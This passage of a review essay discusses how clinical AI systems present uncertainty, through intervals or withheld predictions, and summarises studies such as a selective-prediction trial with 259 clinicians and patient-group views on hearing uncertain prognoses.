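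Of the trial's 2,178 entrants, 22% dropped out, and the rate was higher in the table group (28%) than in either of the others (19%). If every dropout had chosen the wrong drug, the shares choosing the right one would be 18%, 32% and 42%, so dropout probably doesn't change the ranking of the formats. Clinicians might do better than the public with all three formats, but a hospital would be unwise to assume they would also judge their own accuracy better.

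### Intervals on an AI prediction

AI software can present uncertainty by drawing an interval around a prediction or by hiding predictions that are too unreliable to use. Studies of the interval approach have mostly asked clinicians what they think of the intervals.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* surveyed 42 nurses about infection forecasts, and the results show why their approval isn't enough. The system uses motion and door sensors in older adults' homes to predict whether a person has an infection on a given day, and it displays "UTI", "No UTI" or "I don't know". Nurses disliked the wide intervals that a simple method produced and preferred the narrower, calibrated ones. One thought the display could help them decide whether a urine test was worthwhile, a decision where information about uncertainty should be useful.

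But the preferred interval gives little information about the person being monitored. In the paper's formula, the interval centres on 0.25 whenever the model predicts no infection and on 0.75 whenever it predicts one, and its width depends on the model's past errors. Two people with predicted probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 would get the same interval. One nurse asked for the marker to move to the far left or right when the system was completely certain. An interval built this way can't do that, and the nurses couldn't have learned why from the picture.

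Another nurse said that a smaller range would make them more likely to use the system for diagnosis. That is reasonable if the interval is well calibrated, but developers can also narrow an interval by leaving out sources of error. The model was right on 72% of the days when it gave an answer, compared with 69% for the same kind of model without intervals, and the data covered only 117 days from eight homes. Narrow intervals alone would be a poor reason to trust the system. The best remedy is evidence of how often past predictions were right, which one nurse asked for.

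Rollwagen and colleagues gave shift planners and nurses a task with correct answers. The shaded bands lowered their confidence but didn't help them find the days that needed action. The researchers found no significant link between confidence and performance, so the bands seem to have made people less sure in general without helping them tell which forecasts to doubt.

Rollwagen and colleagues also describe studies with more favourable results. In a skin cancer screening task by Cao and colleagues, showing the model's uncertainty as a frequency helped users judge when to rely on it and made them less likely to seek confirmation of their first opinion. Prabhudesai and colleagues watched 17 lay people estimate house prices with a computer's help. Those who saw its uncertainty seemed to think more analytically and rely on it less blindly. These results suggest that wording matters, since readers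 can see directly from a statement like "wrong in about 20 of 100 similar cases" how much to trust a prediction, whereas they have to interpret the width of a band.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

Hiding an unreliable prediction seems safer than showing it with an interval, since clinicians can't misread a prediction they don't see. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In *selective prediction*, the software shows some predictions and leaves the rest to the clinician. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice.

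Each clinician treated nine patients, based on real cases, who had suddenly become severely short of breath. Any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) could have caused this, and each has its own standard treatment. Clinicians worked without AI on the first three cases. For the other six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Half of these six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The researchers randomized whether clinicians saw these predictions or a message that the model "defers to you".

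| Decisions on the conditions with potentially harmful predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the predictions did clear harm. Withholding them removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without any AI. Among 100 conditions that need treatment and 100 that don't, withholding the predictions leads to 11 more missed conditions and one more unnecessary treatment than having no AI. Compared with showing the predictions, it leads to one more missed condition and 14 fewer unnecessary treatments. Withholding is therefore much better than giving bad advice, unless a missed condition is more than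 14 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, but it is worse than having no AI for those conditions.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may take the message as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition, although everyone in that group had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may draw attention to other diseases, such as heart failure when the software gives it a high score and shows nothing for pneumonia. The second explanation would apply only to software that covers several conditions.

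Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians cope with withheld predictions. The rate of missed conditions was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and those who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, so something other than experience might explain it.

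The design probably favors selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system has to rely on the model's own uncertainty, so it would hide many correct predictions and show some confident mistakes. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the differences.

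The finding undermines a common assumption in simulations of such systems, that clinicians who receive no prediction will perform as they would have without the software. The chemotherapy model described earlier would have sent many patients back to clinicians as too uncertain to classify. If those clinicians miss more cases because the software has passed the patient to them, the system will perform worse than a simulation would suggest. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test showing the prediction with a wide interval instead, which could help or hurt. Clinicians would know that the software had checked for the disease, but they might still be drawn towards a number that is probably wrong.

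### Trust, testing and time

The strongest argument for showing uncertainty is that clinicians would trust good predictions and question bad ones. So far, the best support comes from the skin cancer task. In the trial of breathing problems, clinicians who relied on a wrong prediction lost 12 percentage points of accuracy. A display that prevented even half of that loss would be valuable, provided it didn't also make clinicians doubt correct predictions. A fair test would have to include both correct and wrong predictions and measure how often clinicians followed each.

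A second benefit would be more testing when a test would help. The doctors who wanted a biopsy for Debbie had intermediate probabilities in mind, so clinicians seem to look for more information when they are unsure. But those doctors were responding to uncertainty about whether she had the disease, which a single probability already expresses. A wide posterior around that probability is useful only if a test could narrow it. The display could easily include a sentence naming such a test. Without that sentence, a clinician may order a test that can't resolve the doubt.

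The little evidence there is on overload suggests that it is a real problem. Clinicians in the breathing study rated cases as slightly harder when the software withheld predictions (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). The drop in the shift planners' confidence is consistent with this. More people gave up on the Cochrane table than on the plots, although all three groups had the same evidence, so some of the burden comes from poor design and a better format could remove it.

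Delay may matter less than designers fear, at least for reading trials. Bian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers understood a trial faster from a visual display than from the usual report, and were just as accurate. But the clinicians in these studies worked through invented or past cases. A doctor in an emergency department who stops to interpret a distribution delays treatment for a real patient, with no benefit if the mean alone is enough to make the decision.

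A range also lets clinicians emphasise whichever end supports the treatment they already prefer. Suppose the chance of surviving a cancer is 70%, with an interval from 50% to 85%. A doctor who favours aggressive treatment can stress the 50%, and one who wants to spare the patient side effects can stress the 85%. Both would be quoting the software accurately, though neither figure is the best estimate. The trials in this section didn't test for this, but Lehmann's design could be adapted to do so by recording how keen clinicians are on a drug, randomly showing them an interval or a single number, and checking whether the interval makes them more likely to stick to their original view.

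### What reaches the patient

Patients often hear a model's prediction from a doctor, who decides how much of the uncertainty to pass on. Riley and colleagues consulted patient and public groups, who generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. The Ewing sarcoma group thought doctors should tell patients the most likely outcome and add that this estimate is uncertain. One member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty in a model's predictions.

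The same member believed that an interval around a relative's 70% chance of survival might have led to different treatment. The interval alone wouldn't justify a different choice if the best estimate stayed at 70%, but it could have led to one indirectly by prompting the family to ask for a second opinion or a better prediction. The member also said that, whatever they chose, the family would have felt better informed and had a chance to weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects.

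People who join such groups are likely to want more information than most patients, and this member accepted that some families would rather not have it. Riley and colleagues want doctors to tailor explanations of uncertainty to the patient and the setting. A doctor who says that about 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics will die within five years could add, for those who ask, that the true number might be as low as 20 or as high as 40. Patients may confuse uncertainty about that number with uncertainty about whether they will be among those who die.

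Riley and colleagues also expect that patients who learn that a prediction is precise may trust it more, feel less anxious and follow their treatment more closely. They expect that a very uncertain prediction may lead doctor and patient to set the model aside. These effects are plausible, but they offer no trial evidence for them. People can also trust a precise prediction too much, because a narrow interval may leave out most of the ways a model can be wrong.

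Patients may not realise that they have misunderstood. In *Closing the loop*, researchers sent a summary of the results of PREPARE, a trial comparing two antiseptics, to people who had taken part. Of 145 respondents, 97.2% said the summary was easy to understand, but only 37.9% picked the correct interpretation of the results. A doctor who explains a range and asks whether it makes sense will therefore usually hear "yes". Asking patients to explain in their own words what the numbers mean for them would be a better check.
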